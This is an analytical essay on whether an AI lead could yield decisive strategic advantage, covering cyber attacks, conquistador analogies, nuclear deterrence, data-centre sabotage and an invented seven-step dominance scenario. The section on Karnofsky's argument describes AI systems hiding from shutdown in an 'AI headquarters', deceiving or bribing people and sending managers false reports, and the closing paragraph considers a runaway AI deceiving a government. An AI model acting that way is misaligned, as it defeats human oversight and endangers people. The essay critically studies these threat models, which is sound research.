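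Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia's ground invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate. Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks, but relied mainly on artillery, missiles and drones to do lasting damage, including to the power grid. In 2015, hackers had cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand.

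These cases fit the wider pattern Lohn (2025) describes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, in which cyber attacks have caused great financial damage and even deaths, but have directly achieved fewer strategic goals than attacks by land, sea or air. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders have it, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and asked how AI would affect each. He found no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

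Lohn also warns against assuming that cyber attacks will always have small effects. States developed their cyber forces while the major rivals wanted to avoid escalation, so the most capable attackers may have held back. This caution applies well to the United States and China, which have never fought a cyber war with each other, but less well to Russia, which was trying to overthrow Ukraine's government in 2022 and had little reason to spare Ukrainian networks. Even that case isn't conclusive, because, as Lohn mentions, Russia's hackers may have had too little warning of the invasion to prepare.

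If slow preparation has been the problem, AI could help a lot. Lohn adds that commanders can't rely on cyber attacks because they so often fail, and that making many more attempts would raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of ten independent attacks had a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89 per cent. But if each also had a 5 per cent chance of causing enough damage to start a war, the chance of starting a war would be 40 per cent.

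Cyber weapons are also poor for making threats. A country can parade its nuclear missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit, the target can fix it. A leader in AI would therefore struggle to coerce its rivals without attacking them. It might succeed by repeatedly breaking into their systems through different flaws, since, as Lohn notes, governments already respect skilled hacking teams without knowing exactly what those teams can do.

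### Small forces and large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that a takeover doesn't require more power than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took several of the main Indian Ocean ports.

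Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders' greater experience of conquest also made them better at strategy and diplomacy, so they knew which promises they could break and which groups they could turn against each other. By analogy, an AI system might need only a modest lead in cunning and some better software. It could also work through people by advising a faction that gradually came to depend on it.

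Historians such as Matthew Restall object that stories like this credit the Spaniards for a war fought largely by their native allies. Well over nine tenths of the army that besieged the Aztec capital came from Tlaxcala and other native states, which had their own reasons to fight. Much of the evidence for Spanish cunning comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, that the Spaniards wrote to present their conquest as a just war.

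Another objection is that disease helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that losing 90 per cent of its people would make an empire ten times weaker, which is too little to explain defeat by so few. His critics answer that a society losing people on that scale may also lose its ability to organise a defence. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high here, since most of the deaths came in the decades after the conquests.

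Some attempts at conquest failed, though Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four people from that force reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept the Spaniards out for centuries, and Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden.

The successful conquests show that a small force can dominate a large population if it gains control of other people's soldiers and taxes. They are weak evidence that it can do so through information alone, because the invaders brought steel, horses and ocean-going ships that their opponents could not copy in time. By 1536 the Incas had learned to ambush cavalry in mountain passes, but the Spaniards already held their capital.

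### Winning by numbers

In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

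Because people could try to switch the AI systems off, Karnofsky expects the systems to wait until they have somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's data centre while sending its managers false reports of useful work. A headquarters with enough weapons and human allies could make governments reluctant to attack it, as small but well-armed countries do now.

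Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies and countries would not help, because all the AI systems might work together against humans. But it assumes that cooperation in order to explore the consequences. Systems with different goals, or systems that stayed loyal to different owners, could report one another. The argument also does not show that AI could win without new apparatus, since the scenario includes headquarters with factories that build robots and drones, and laboratories that develop biological weapons. Some versions of the scenario could avoid the need for new apparatus, for instance if people had already put AI in charge of large numbers of military drones.

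### Winning by persuasion alone

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of whether persuasion alone could be enough, and lists peaceful ways a leading country might get others to accept its control of AI. It could demonstrate what its systems can do, promise convincingly to share the benefits and not to attack, or persuade other governments that advanced AI is too dangerous for them to build. If a rival stopped its own programme for that last reason while the leading country continued, the leading country would be much closer to a decisive advantage. However, a rival that took the danger seriously would have good reason to demand that the leading country stop too.

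Nuclear weapons offer little protection against persuasion, because they deter attacks but cannot make citizens loyal. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Economic failure and nationalism did much more to end it than foreign propaganda, so its breakup shows that a nuclear power can collapse from within, but not that an outsider can cause the collapse.

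An outsider would also have to sustain its influence for years, but in trials most of an AI's effect on opinions faded within months. A rival government could ban the outsider's chatbots and offer citizens its own. Persuasion would probably work better on a few leaders than on a whole population, but their successors could restart the programme.

### Nuclear forces and disconnected systems

According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligent AI to make nuclear retaliation impossible, through means that include cyberwarfare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the survival of nuclear deterrence as one way an American attempt to dominate through AI could fail.

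The attacker would have to disable almost all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the rival has 12 separate units, such as submarines and groups of missiles, and a cyber attack has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one independently. The chance of disabling all 12 is only 28 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require a chance of more than 99.9 per cent against each unit. But if all 12 units shared the same flawed software, a single attack might have a 90 per cent chance of disabling them all. The attacker couldn't safely test such an attack beforehand, so a government would have to risk nuclear retaliation against its cities on the basis of an estimate.

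Some arrangements leave very little to hack. Every British nuclear-armed submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack destroys the government. A hacker can't change that letter but might corrupt the missiles' software while the submarine is in port.

Stuxnet shows that disconnecting a system doesn't make it safe. An AI agent could be more dangerous than Stuxnet inside a disconnected network, because it could decide what to do without instructions from outside. But Lohn points out that such an agent may have to run on the victim's own machines, which may be too weak for a capable model. A defender, by contrast, can give its AI as much hardware as it likes.

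Lohn expects AI to make it easier in some ways to disconnect devices from the internet, since a device with a good model built in may not need it. But he warns that organisations may remove manual controls once AI runs their equipment, and that their staff may forget how to use the ones that remain. Ukraine's engineers could restore the power in 2015 because they could still operate switches by hand.

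### Data centres as targets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into dominance. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side knows that the other will sabotage any project that comes too close to dominance. A rival could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bomb the large data centres, which can't be hidden.

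Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already carry out such threats. They say that leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is weak, and that a powerful state could block supplies of advanced chips for months or years. If they are right, even a leader in AI that worked entirely through computers would depend on a few buildings that a country with much worse AI could destroy.

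A rival that cut off the leader's supply of new chips would mainly slow the leader's growth, because the chips it already had could run for years. But without electricity, the leader would have to stop as soon as its backup power ran out. It might protect itself by spreading its computers over many sites and countries, but this would be expensive and would make its models easier to steal.

The rivals would first have to notice the danger. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that they might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without cause. Better algorithms are especially hard to detect, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is answering customers or redesigning itself. If the leader could also break into its rivals' intelligence agencies, it might be able to feed them false reports.

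Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have time to act, because most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Agreed inspections could give rivals earlier warning. Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would still be useful, because the leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and rivals would learn its intentions from its refusal to allow inspections.

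According to *Against racing to AGI*, if AI helped companies secure their projects against hackers and spies, rivals could threaten those projects only with missiles, and each crisis would be more likely to end in war. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that deterrence based on threats of sabotage would be stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. These disagreements are mainly about how to keep the peace. Even if sabotage is a dangerous basis for deterrence, a leader in AI would have to worry about it, because a frightened rival might attack anyway.

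### How long a lead has to last

Defenders with similar AI could find and repair many of the flaws that an attacker would use, so a lead has to be large enough to overcome their defences and last long enough for the leader to stop them catching up. Bletchley Park kept its lead for years because the Germans did not know about it. Before Mythos Preview, by contrast, the best freely available AI models were only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks.

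Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that a decisive lead was likely, because China and the United States were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a few months into a much larger gap. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old speed. Whether a software explosion could go that fast on existing chips is uncertain, and a rival that stole the model would erase most of the gap at once.

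Keeping thieves out of a network may be harder than breaking into one. Lohn imagines a superior defender that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and an inferior attacker that finds only a thousand. If even one of those thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the attacker has no way in. So a leader in AI might break into every rival's network and still be unable to protect its own.

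Resilience can also shorten the time for which a lead is useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry made a first strike less attractive. The strategy would make a country's AI industry resilient, so that a rival had less to gain by attacking it. RAND, the research organisation that published the strategy, argues elsewhere that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption that AI causes. Coping better would help little if the winner had already forced that country to close its data centres.

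### A scenario in seven steps

Amadori and colleagues mention a version of the dominance doctrine in which a group of democracies stays ahead in AI and then presses other countries to accept limits on their own AI. The invented scenario below fills in some of the stages. It starts with a government that has AI about a year ahead of every rival's and controls the companies that built it.

| Step | What the AI contributes | Physical means | Whose they are |
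|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect and extend the lead | Research on better models, computer security | Data centres and electricity | The leader's companies' |
| 2. Learn what rivals plan | Codebreaking, intrusions and analysis | Existing networks | The rivals' and telephone companies' |
| 3. Win allies | Negotiating advice, protection for allies' computers | Few beyond the leader's computers | The leader's |
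| 4. Restrict rivals' supply of chips | Detection of smuggling | Chip factories and customs posts | Allied companies' and governments' |
| 5. Delay rivals' AI projects | Software sabotage | Data centres | The rivals' |
| 6. Make rivals accept inspections | Strategy and persuasion | Money, trade and armed forces | The leader's and its allies' |
| 7. Enforce the agreement for decades | Analysis of inspection reports | Inspectors and armed forces | The leader's and its allies' |

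The leader would have a decisive strategic advantage only after step 6, when it could stop its rivals from catching up. It could get there without building a new kind of weapon or waiting for a laboratory experiment. But nearly every step would need machines or people in the physical world, many of them owned or employed by others.

Step 4 depends on allies that may prefer to sell chips to both sides. They might also fear the leader more than they fear its rivals, since a country strong enough to dominate its rivals could dominate its allies too. Better negotiating advice could help the leader find terms that each ally would accept, but it couldn't make an ally trust a promise that nobody could enforce later.

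Steps 5 and 6 are the most dangerous. A rival that finds sabotage in its data centres may guess what is coming and bomb the leader's. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the leader can't simply order it to admit inspectors. The leader would have to be able to prevent retaliation, or offer enough money, technology and security that the rival would rather accept than resist. A rival that accepted such an offer might withdraw its consent if the leader broke the agreement.

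If each of the first six steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, all six would succeed about 74 per cent of the time. But the chances would not be independent. A leader that read its rivals' messages could see a failure coming and change the plan, while a single leak in step 2 could turn allies and rivals against it at the same time.

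A private company or a runaway AI system would have more to do before step 4. It has no customs posts, diplomats or army, so it would have to win over or deceive a government that has them. The leader's own soldiers and officials could also refuse to cooperate, as Mir Jafar's troops did when they stood aside at Plassey. Refusal would be less likely if robots replaced them, but someone would have to build the robots first.
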